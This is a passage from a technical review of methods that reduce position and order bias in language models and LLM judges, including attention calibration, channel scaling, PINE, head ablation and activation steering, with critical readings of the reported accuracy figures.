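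The edit raises the second document's share of attention from 29%, the lowest of any document, to 79%. Subtraction moved it into first place, and the softmax then widened its lead. Because the edit both removes a bias and sharpens attention, comparing the edited model with an unedited one does not show how much each change contributes. However, Hsieh and colleagues report that the results barely depend on $t$. The example is also sensitive to errors in the dummy measurement. If the dummy had received 3.5 in the second position instead of 3.0, the second document's share would be 58%.

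Calibration raised the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Tulu, in 22 of 24 combinations of model, dataset, number of documents and position of the right document. With the right document in the middle, the gains were roughly 5 to 15 points. Both losses came from Vicuna on real search questions with the right document first, where accuracy fell from 74.4% to 70.8% with 10 documents and from 71.9% to 66.4% with 20. A drop is expected there, because the bias had been helping the unedited model answer those questions correctly.

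Calibration needs about one extra run of the model per position, so a long list requires a lot of compute. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that the bias may help when a text puts its important content at the beginning and end.

### Scaling one dimension of the residual stream

Yu and colleagues edit the position signal that the layers add to the residual stream. They assumed that a single dimension, or channel, of the stream would rise or fall steadily with a token's position in the text. To find one, they averaged the activations over 2,000 random strings, which cancels out the content and leaves the position. Every model they examined had such channels in most of its layers.

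Testing thousands of channels one by one would take almost three days for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the method narrows the search first. It keeps a channel if a curve fitted to the channel's values only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers. It then tests the ten smoothest of these channels on 100 retrieval examples and selects the channel and scaling factor with the lowest loss. The whole search takes about ten minutes.

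Scaling the chosen channel everywhere made the models unstable. The final method therefore changes only the attention of the last token, and only in the middle layers. If $S$ multiplies the chosen channel by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest of the vector alone, the last token $l$ computes its weights from

$$\bar q_l = R_l\,W_Q S h_l, \qquad \bar k_j = R_j\,W_K S h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the stream at token $j$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's usual query and key matrices, and $R_j$ is the position encoding. The values stay as they were, so the edit changes where the head looks and leaves alone the information it fetches from each place.

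In Vicuna-7B, a factor above 1 moved attention further toward the beginning, and a negative factor moved it toward the end. Accuracy was highest between 0.5 and −1, where attention was fairly even. A factor that is too negative replaces the bias toward the beginning with a bias toward the end.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each intervention, by the position of the correct item. The first two rows come from Hsieh and colleagues' tests with 20 documents, and the others from Yu and colleagues' tests with 140 key–value pairs.

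| Intervention and model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, Vicuna-7B | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Calibration, Tulu-2-7B | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Channel scaling, Gemma-1.1-7B | 98.6 → 97.6 | 62.4 → 97.6 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| Channel scaling, Vicuna-7B | 98.4 → 95.4 | 0.2 → 12.6 | 0.2 → 20.4 |
| Channel scaling, MPT-30B | 71.4 → 99.0 | 31.6 → 48.6 | 74.0 → 69.4 |
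| Channel scaling, Llama-2-13B | 74.2 → 41.2 | 70.4 → 49.6 | 86.8 → 84.8 |

For Gemma, accuracy in the middle rises to the level of the ends and accuracy at the ends hardly changes, which is about as good a result as such an edit can get. Llama-2-13B got worse at every position, although the search had used examples of the same task. One possible reason is that the search tries only the factors 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. It doesn't include 1, which would leave the model unchanged, so it picks the least harmful edit even when every edit does harm. On questions with 20 documents, the same model improved, rising from 40.4% to 45.0% when the right document was in the middle.

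Editing the position encoding is even riskier. Yu and colleagues compared their method with Ms-PoE, which rescales RoPE by a different factor in each head. Ms-PoE raised Vicuna-7B's average on key–value retrieval from 20.0% to 32.3%, slightly more than channel scaling did, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 82.3% to zero and Qwen1.5-7B's from 79.6% to 2.2%. Vicuna's gain is evidence that RoPE matters in trained models, whatever its role at initialisation.

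Channel scaling had only small side effects on other abilities in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked. Scores on MMLU and on a task that involves giving events in chronological order, which depends on position, stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Turning down an over-weighted candidate

Calibration and channel scaling both start from an estimate of what position contributes. *Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) describes ATLAS, a method that starts from the answer the model prefers. ATLAS targets stereotyping and has no component for option order. A typical prompt mentions a grandson and a grandfather booking a cab and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should give the two about equal probability.

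ATLAS measures the bias as a ratio,

$$b = \frac{P(C_1)}{P(C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ is the candidate that the model prefers. It selects the three layers in which the last token attends most to $C_1$ and multiplies that attention by a factor $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 1:

$$\tilde a_{T,j} = \lambda\, a_{T,j} \quad \text{for every token } j \text{ of } C_1,$$

where $T$ is the last token of the prompt. As written, the formula leaves the other weights unchanged, so the head's total attention falls below one. A search works through the three layers in turn and lowers $\lambda$ until $b$ stops approaching 1. It repeats this for every prompt.

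Adiga and colleagues summarise the results as the average of $\exp(1-b)$, which is 1 for a perfectly even model. A model that gives the grandfather a probability of 0.6 and the grandson 0.3 has $b = 2$ and scores 0.37. If the edit brings the probabilities to 0.47 and 0.43, the score is 0.91. Across their datasets, the average score rose by 0.31 for GPT-J but only 0.13 for Llama 3, the newest of the four models. In GPT-J, editing the selected layers reduced the bias more than editing random layers or the layers with the least attention to the candidate. The text remained about as fluent as before.

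These scores are less impressive than they look, because the search adjusts each prompt until the measured quantity improves. They show that attention to a name causally affects the choice, but they don't show that it caused the original preference.

The objective is also wrong for most order effects. Suppose one of two essays is clearly better and a judge gives it a probability of 0.8 in both orders. The judge has no position bias, but ATLAS would still push that probability toward 0.5 and erase a correct judgment. To adapt the method, a developer would have to choose $\lambda$ so that each essay keeps the same probability in both orders. That requires running both orders, and the developer could then average the two results without editing the model.

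### Recomputing attention so that order cannot matter

PINE, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the attention computation so that the order of segments marked by the user cannot affect the result. These might be two answers being compared or a set of documents. The method does not require estimating the bias, and it preserves the order of words within each segment.

The first change is to the attention mask, which now lets every segment attend to every other, so the first answer can draw on the second as well. Within each segment, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens.

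The second change concerns position encodings, which would otherwise bring the input order back in. PINE first measures how strongly segments match without any position encoding. The importance of segment $D_2$ to segment $D_1$ is

$$I(D_1,D_2) = \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_1}\sum_{j\in D_2}\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

When Wang and colleagues did not divide the sum by the length $|D_2|$, the models began to favour long segments instead of well-placed ones. Once the scores are computed, each segment gets its own ordering of the others. When $D_1$ is attending, it is placed last, with the most important of the others just before it and the least important furthest away. If $D_2$ matters more to $D_1$ than $D_3$ does, the positions run $D_3, D_2, D_1$, regardless of their order in the prompt. The segments are ranked in the same way for the tokens after them,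 including those of the answer.

The proof of invariance goes layer by layer. The vectors that enter the first layer depend only on the tokens, so they are the same in every order. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on the order, then neither do the importance scores, the positions derived from them or the output of attention. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the vectors it passes to the next layer do not depend on the order either. The proof requires both changes in every layer and head and at every token, so PINE cannot be limited to a few heads.

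The guarantee covers only segments whose text stays the same when they move, so it does not rule out label bias when the first option is always labelled A.

Removing position bias also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across all the pairs, Qwen1.5-4B scored 29.5% when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 58.2% in either order, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

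The main result is a gain of 8 to 10 points on pairs that involve reasoning. The table gives accuracies in percent for most of the models. The average of the two fixed orders was added for this report and is calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
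| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues measure PINE's gain against the random order. But a random order should score about the average of the two fixed orders, and in several rows it scores lower than both. Measured against that average, the gain falls from 8.1 points to almost nothing for Llama-3-8B and from 8.7 to about 3.5 for Llama-3-70B, while Qwen1.5-72B loses nearly 7 points. Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen2.5-72B keep more of their gains. PINE removes the dependence on order in all of these models, but its effect on accuracy is less consistent than the reported gains suggest.

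On questions with retrieved documents, PINE was 1.2 points better than the unedited Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 10 documents and 2.0 points worse with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that the importance scores become less reliable as the number of documents grows. On this task, PINE protects users from the worst positions at about the same average accuracy. An older method, which blocks attention between segments and gives them all the same positions, is equally invariant to segment order, but on the reasoning pairs Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% with it, compared with 73.4% with PINE. The model evidently compares segments better when they can attend to each other.

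PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run for two answers and about eight times as long for 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so PINE could probably run faster.

### The gap between attention and output

All these methods assume that attention shows what a model uses, or that changing attention changes what the model uses. The second assumption has good support, since Yu and colleagues found that raising attention to the right key–value pair directly raised accuracy. The first has weaker support. Rahimi and colleagues avoided raw attention weights because earlier research had found that they don't reliably measure what contributes to an output. A head can attend strongly to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

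In Hsieh and colleagues' results, better attention to the right document did not bring a proportionate gain in correct answers. They placed that document in the middle of 20 and ranked them all by Vicuna's average attention. It came in the top three only 21% of the time, compared with 15% by chance, yet the model answered 47% of such questions correctly. Some answers may have come from its training, or a few heads may have located the document even though the average over all heads did not reflect this. Calibrated attention ranked the right document in the top three 68% of the time, but accuracy rose by only nine points, to 56%.

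Attention sorting reorders the prompt without changing the model. It repeatedly moves the documents that receive the most attention to a place the model favours, exploiting the position bias that calibration tries to remove. In Hsieh and colleagues' results, sorting has higher average accuracy than calibration in five of eight combinations of model, dataset and number of documents. On one synthetic dataset with 20 documents, Tulu averaged 94.2% with sorting and 84.5% with calibration. On real search questions with 20 documents, however, Tulu averaged 44.6% with sorting, slightly worse than with no intervention, and 53.9% with calibration.

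Sorting can work better than calibration partly because moving a document changes everything the model computes about it, from the first layer on. Calibration rescales attention only in the later half of the layers, after earlier layers have added information about the document's position to the residual stream. If this information affects later layers other than through their attention weights, rescaling those weights will not undo that effect.

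Gains also shrink on tasks that resemble ordinary use. On LongBench, a set of 16 tasks including summarising, answering questions and completing code, channel scaling changed the average scores of eight models by 0 to 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that position bias has little influence on such tasks. They also expect little further improvement on the traditional retrieval tests from models such as Qwen2.5, which already score close to the maximum.

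## Ablating the attention heads that carry position bias

Rescaling attention changes how much a head attends to each position, but the head still writes to the residual stream. Ablating the head removes that output, including any content the model needs.

### Ranking, ablating and checking

The researcher asks each question in both orders and measures the bias gap. They then ablate one head at a time and measure the gap again. If $G$ is the average gap in the intact model and $G_{-h}$ the gap without head $h$, the head's causal effect on the bias is

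$$e_h = G - G_{-h}.$$

After ranking the heads by $e_h$, the researcher ablates the top few together and reports the proportional reduction in $G$, $1 - G_{-S}/G$, where $S$ is the set of ablated heads. The joint ablation requires a separate run because its effect rarely equals the sum of the single-head effects.

Ablation can shrink the gap just by damaging the model, since a model so broken that it gives both options a probability of 0.5 has no gap. Researchers therefore ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control, preferably several sets from the same layers, and check that the model still answers well. They also need to test the ranking on new questions, because some of a thousand heads will reduce the gap on any one set of questions by chance.

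A smaller gap prevents only some flips. In the workshop question from the start of this report, the content effect was 0.32 and the position effect 0.52, in log-odds. If ablation halves the position effect to 0.26, the probability of keeping the promise is 0.64 when that option comes first and 0.515 when it comes second, so the answer no longer flips. If the content effect were 0.2, the answer would still flip.

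### UniBias

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, ablated attention heads in models given prompts with a few solved examples before the question. With such prompts, models often favour the label of the last example. In Llama-2-7B, the team traced part of this bias to head 29 in layer 16. They gave the model one positive and one negative film review as examples, followed by each of 40 test reviews in turn. Head 29 attended mainly to the last example, whichever order the examples were in. Head 19 in the same layer divided its attention about evenly between the examples, but usually gave slightly more to the one whose label was correct for the test review. Choosing the label of the example that head 19 attended to more would have classified 35 of the 40 reviews correctly, so ablating the whole layer would have removed a useful head along with a biased one.

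On four-option science questions, another head favoured whichever option came first, while the MLPs favoured the letter A. Position bias and label bias therefore had separate sources in this model.

UniBias selects attention heads by their direct effect on the label logits and uses ablation only to test whole sets of components. It estimates the direct effect with the logit lens, which compares a head's output directly with the model's vocabulary vectors. The method marks a head as biased if it affects the labels strongly, favours some of them, and does so almost equally on questions with different answers. (The printed formula for favouring some labels adds signed deviations from a mean, which always sum to zero, so it presumably omits absolute values.) UniBias applies the same criteria to individual vectors inside the MLPs. A search then tries different thresholds for these criteria on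 20 examples per class and keeps the set of components whose removal makes the average label logits most even.

Removing both attention heads and MLP vectors raised average accuracy on 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2-7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in Llama-2-13B. In the 7B model, removing only heads raised the average by 2.6 points, and removing only MLP vectors raised it by 1.3. The gains were small on questions with lettered options. The 7B model improved from 41.7% to 44.8% on MMLU and from 51.9% to 53.1% on the science questions, while the 13B model improved by at most 0.3 points on each. Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than whether individual answers changed, so their results are only weak evidence that ablation keeps answers stable when the options are reordered.

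The heads that carried position bias overlapped somewhat between tasks. Removing one common set from Llama-2-7B raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.8% to 74.0%, close to the 74.8% achieved by choosing heads separately for each task.

Later work applied head masking to social bias. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) introduced DiffHeads. Alam audited the method's ambiguous head scores, and in every valid test, masking the heads it selects moved answers slightly toward unfairness. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) zeroes the top-ranked heads in BERT and GPT-2 models. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study order effects in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, using UniBias as a baseline for a training method. They warn that masking heads may remove features the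 model needs for reasoning.

### Position heads in 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram provide the broadest test of ablation against position bias, ablating heads in 41 open-weight judge models as they compared pairs of answers. Ablating the top-ranked heads reduced the bias gap by 33–54%. Ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%, so general damage to the model explains little of the effect.

Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the gap by 51% on other benchmarks. This result is more useful to a developer, who would want to find the heads once and then ablate them on new comparisons. It also makes it unlikely that the heads were just a lucky selection. However, the 51% measures the change in the size of the gap, not how many verdicts stopped flipping or became correct. The team could not edit the five largest judges in the study, which have 70 billion parameters or more, because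 doing so needed too much memory.

The same experiments help explain why direct logit attribution, with its rank correlation of 0.31, identified the wrong components. About 82% of the biased effect reached the output indirectly, through later components. The share passing through MLPs was 63% and the share passing through attention was 39%; these were calculated separately and need not add up to 100%. The logit lens that UniBias relies on also measures only direct effects, so it would probably miss many heads that contribute to position bias.

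The MLPs may have the larger share only because they convert what the heads pass on, not because they create the bias. Ablating a head also removes its effect through the MLPs. But bias that starts in an MLP, such as Llama-2's preference for the letter A, can remain even after every biased head is ablated.

Mukherjee and Sitaram could change a judge's verdict at layers well before those where it became readable. They did this by copying residual-stream vectors from a run with the answers swapped. In the median judge, this reversed the verdict from 58% of the way through the layers onward, while the verdict became readable with the logit lens only at 91%. The 58% figure is rough because they tried ten depths on 8–12 pairs per judge. Still, an edit restricted to the last few layers would come after much of the decision had been made.

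Random controls also revealed an artefact in the study's own results for reward models, which output a score instead of a verdict. Attribution at first seemed to match causal effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, but the corrected figure was 0.32.

### Less bias without better judgment

Many judges also prefer longer answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe to read length from the residual stream and took the probe's weights, scaled to length one, as a direction $\hat u$. They then removed that direction from the stream:

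$$h' = h - (\hat u \cdot h)\,\hat u.$$

The edit changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a much weaker preference in the opposite direction. Agreement with human labels did not change, so reducing the bias did not make the judge rely more on quality.

Removing one bias can make another more harmful. Order averaging raised 50 judges' mean accuracy on eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. Position bias had partly masked the judges' preference for long answers there. When a judge picks the first answer regardless of content, it is right about half the time, which is more often than when it follows a misleading cue. Ablating position heads could also lower accuracy on such pairs.

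### Reading the judge instead of repairing it

Mukherjee and Sitaram's main remedy for poor verdicts is a probe that predicts the human preference from the judge's activations. The user takes this prediction in place of the verdict, but the judge itself still gives the same biased answer. The probe's stability under reordering also comes from running the judge in both orders and averaging the activations before classifying them.

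The table shows mean accuracy in percent for 50 judges. The "length alone" column comes from a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Order averaging | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
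| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probe's largest gains come where length predicts the right answer, and on RewardBench 2 the length classifier beats the probe. Part of the gain therefore comes from learning a pattern in the benchmark. The probe also uses more than length, since the LLMBar probe stayed well above chance after the researchers removed length and other surface features. But when they applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, it did 29 points worse than the verdict, so a user needs labelled comparisons that resemble the ones to be judged.

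Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared a smaller probe, trained on 256 human labels, with simpler fixes on six judges and four benchmarks. The judges' plain verdicts were right 56.8% of the time. Accuracy was 58.1% with a majority vote over five repeated verdicts, 60.0% with order averaging, 61.7% with a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position, and 68.2% with the probe. All of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it did slightly worse than the other methods. The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe learns from the labels.

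Retraining has produced mixed results. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4% in a test with four judges and three benchmarks, while the probe reached 63.4% with the same 256 labels. Retraining every weight of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe on the original judge reached 75.3%. The loss came from safety comparisons, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the training settings, and they do not claim that a probe beats careful retraining. On this evidence, LoRA looks like the stronger option for a developer who can retrain.

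### Why some of the bias survives

The simplest explanation for the remaining gap is that other components also carry the bias. Heads just below the cut-off may contribute, and so may MLPs. Ablating a head also changes the input to every later component, and those components may respond in ways that hide part of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this response. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower that logit by the same amount. Self-repair is the discrepancy,

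$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where DE stands for direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, including every head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, but for the same head it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. If position heads behave the same way, ablating them will remove the bias from some comparisons and leave much of it in others.

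Part of the self-repair comes from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. This rescaling should matter much less for position bias, which depends on the difference between two logits. In the first order of the workshop question, adding the content and position effects gives a log-odds of 0.84. Enlarging everything by 2% would add only about 0.02 to that value, compared with 0.4 for a logit of 20.

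Another part of the self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop when that output disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair works this way. They think the compensating components were already opposing the head before the ablation, rather than switching on in response to it.

They tested the idea on models that judge whether a statement is true. Each statement had a partner that differed in one attribute and had the opposite answer. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured the contribution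 of each later component $r$ to the verdict and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the values at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of a component's range. A component that switched on only after a loss would instead have given a flat line followed by a rise. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68, and Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights because they oppose the core signal less as it weakens.

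The two accounts imply different repairs. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the first option, but ablating it lowers them by only 0.2. If backups switched on, they now add 0.3, and the developer should find and ablate them too. If a counterweight had been subtracting 0.3 all along, the head's net contribution was only 0.2, and the ablation removed all of it. The remaining bias must then come from elsewhere, and ablating the counterweight in the intact model would make the bias worse.

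Varying the strength of a position head's signal in steps could show which account applies to position bias. Ahmad and colleagues studied only the true/false task and a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven acted as counterweights. Counterweights may be less common elsewhere, because the study selected components linked to words for truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out true backups.

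### How the replacement value changes the result

Replacing a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another prompt (resampling) can lead to different conclusions about the same head. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while using its average output did so on 99% and resampling on 91%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head's own contribution to the logit had been positive.

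Ahmad and colleagues place all three choices on their scale of signal strength. If a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, then replacing its value with $v$ produces the strength

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If a component's value is 3 in one order and 1 in the other, then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. In the first order, replacing the value with the midpoint gives a strength of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a strength of −2, which is further from normal than using the value from the reversed prompt. Any fixed replacement makes the component's output identical in both orders, but zero also pushes that output outside its usual range, and later components may respond to this as well as to the missing signal. The average is safer here, though not always neutral. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it produced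 strengths with magnitudes of up to 5.1 on pairs whose two values were close together.

Replacing a position head with its average output does not remove the bias if the head adds the same bias on every question. For example, if a head adds 0.3 to the log-odds of A on every two-option question, its average output on such questions also adds 0.3. The table compares this head with the component from the previous example.

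| Replacement | Head that always adds 0.3 to A | Component with values 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Push removed | 0 in both orders, outside the usual range |
| Average over two-option questions | Push of 0.3 remains | 2 in both orders |
| Value from another two-option question | Push of about 0.3 remains | About 3 or 1, depending on the question |

UniBias looks for heads whose effect is nearly constant, so it has to switch them off completely. Replacing their outputs with averages would preserve most of that effect, and a study that did this could wrongly conclude that such heads play no part in position bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram call their intervention a knockout but don't specify what replaces the heads' outputs, so their 33–54% is hard to compare with results from other ablation studies.

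## Steering activations against order effects

If an attention head adds a constant amount to the log-odds of A, we can estimate and subtract just that amount, which is a more limited edit than ablating the head. Activation steering does this with a fixed vector.

### Building a steering vector

The researcher runs the model on $N$ matched pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that brings out the bias and one control that does not, and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token, usually the last token of the prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

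$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{bias}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{control}}.$$

Averaging largely cancels the content of individual questions and keeps whatever separates the two sets of prompts consistently. That may be the bias, or any other consistent difference. When the model runs on a new prompt, the researcher replaces the stream $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

The edit can apply to the last token of the prompt or to every token, including those the model generates. The meaning of the strength $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$. If $v$ is the raw difference, a strength of 1 removes the average gap between the two sets. If the researcher first scales $v$ to length one, $\alpha$ is a distance in the residual stream, and activations there vary in typical size between models and layers. Strengths from different studies are therefore not comparable.

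Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The first holds the evidence for the option listed first, and the second holds a push toward that option whatever its content. Their sum is the log-odds of choosing the first option. Two training questions give these values:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out the bias | (1.1, 0.9) | (−0.7, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Control | (0.9, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) |

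The steering vector is (0.1, 0.5). Its first component is an error, left over because the evidence did not cancel completely.

The workshop question has a content effect of 0.32 and a position effect of 0.52. The stream is therefore (0.32, 0.52) when the promise comes first and (−0.32, 0.52) when it comes second. The table shows the log-odds of the first option and the resulting choice at three strengths.

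| Strength | Promise listed first | Promise listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84, keep it | 0.20, break it |
| 1 | 0.24, keep it | −0.40, keep it |
| 2 | −0.36, break it | −1.00, keep it |

At a strength of 1, the edit removes 0.60, slightly more than the bias, and the answer no longer flips. At a strength of 2, the model favours the second position, and the answer flips again.

Subtracting the activations for one question presented in two orders cancels the position bias and leaves the content, because the push toward the first position is 0.52 in both orders. A researcher who wants to steer against position bias therefore needs a different pair of prompts, and the choice of pair largely determines what the vector contains.

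### Demonstrations of a positional rule

One option is to write inputs that demonstrate the bias. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang et al., 2024) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its method, SteerFair, starts from rules such as "always choose the first option". The researchers append "yes" to a question that ends "answer yes or no", and "no" to the same question ending "answer no or yes". Both demonstrations follow the rule and can be written without knowing the right answer. A second set of demonstrations always gives the last option. For questions with more than two options, the researchers rotate the options through the positions instead of using every possible order.

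SteerFair edits individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. For each rule, it records a head's output at the last token of every demonstration and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the outputs vary most. It makes the directions for the different rules perpendicular to one another, averages them and subtracts the average from the selected heads' outputs. It then rescales each output to its original length.

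Unlike a mean difference, this method uses no control set. PCA normally subtracts the average of the data, which would also remove whatever all demonstrations of a rule have in common, possibly including the rule itself. PCA also does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to more bias. The construction alone therefore gives little reason to think that the direction represents position bias, so the evidence must come from the results.

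Adila and colleagues tested three models. They found the directions using 1,000 unlabelled examples each from ScienceQA (school science questions with two to five options) and Visual Genome Relation (yes/no questions about captions). The test sets had 4,241 and 9,576 items, respectively. The table gives the average (in percent) and standard deviation (in percentage points) of accuracy across orders.

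| Dataset and model | Average accuracy | Spread across orders |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, LLaVA-13B | 64.3 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 1.7 |
| ScienceQA, IDEFICS-9B | 59.0 → 58.7 | 18.1 → 15.2 |
| ScienceQA, InstructBLIP-13B | 56.3 → 56.9 | 21.3 → 9.2 |
| Visual Genome, LLaVA-13B | 71.0 → 71.5 | 12.6 → 5.4 |
| Visual Genome, IDEFICS-9B | 52.6 → 52.1 | 15.1 → 6.0 |
| Visual Genome, InstructBLIP-13B | 51.4 → 50.3 | 24.2 → 0.6 |

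The spread fell in every row, and average accuracy barely changed. On MME, a third benchmark with its own scoring scale, the spread fell from 65 to 3 for LLaVA and from 50 to 2 for IDEFICS but stayed at 15 for InstructBLIP.

InstructBLIP's result on Visual Genome is the largest reduction in the table but the least useful, because its accuracy became almost independent of order at 50.3%, which is chance for a yes/no question. LLaVA's result on the same dataset is much better evidence for the method, since its accuracy stayed well above chance while its spread more than halved.

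The baseline was Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier steering method that learns its directions from labelled answers. According to the abstract, SteerFair surpasses the 100-label version of this baseline by 10.86 "accuracy points". That figure is the average difference in spread over the six rows above. The average difference in accuracy is about 2 points.

SteerFair also needs labels at one stage, because Adila and colleagues chose the steering strength and the number of heads by performance on a labeled validation set. Without tuning, and with a strength of 1 in every head, LLaVA's spread on Visual Genome fell further, to 2.3, but its accuracy dropped four points to 67.0%.

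Directions from one yes/no dataset sometimes worked on another. A direction from MME reduced LLaVA's spread on Visual Genome to 1.5 and raised its accuracy to 73.2%, better results than the direction from Visual Genome itself gave. With a direction from Visual Genome, InstructBLIP's MME score fell from 1,176 to 844 and its spread rose from 15 to 55. Adila and colleagues conclude that the directions generalise, but this holds for only some of the models.

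### A reference point without an order

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied position bias using 5,781 items, each with several documents that disagree. About half of the items have a right answer, and the others ask for a summary that should draw on every document. The researchers measured how evenly a summary drew on the documents by estimating how much each one raised the summary's likelihood. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first document accounted for 69% of the total on items about different people or things with the same name, which had three documents on average. Shuffling the documents did not help, because whichever one came first dominated.

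For an item with $K$ documents, they run the model on each document separately and average the $K$ final-token vectors. This average, the neutral centre $\mu$, is their reference point. It does not depend on document order because each prompt contains only one document. They then run the prompt with all the documents and call its final-token vector $c$. At every layer, $c$ was shifted from $\mu$ toward the first document's vector.

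The steering direction points from the average combined vector back to the average centre:

$$u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\lVert\bar\mu - \bar c\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha u.$$

Yang and colleagues calculated $u$ from 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80% with $\alpha = 1$. The table shows results with the edit applied at every generation step. It also includes context-aware steering, an alternative that makes a model rely more on its documents in general and has no component for order. The first three rows give accuracy in percent. The others give an imbalance score, where 0 means all documents contributed equally and 100 means one contributed everything. With two documents, shares of 70% and 30% would score 40.

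| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: unedited | Context | Centre | GPT-OSS-20B: unedited | Context | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed inferences | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Misinformation | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
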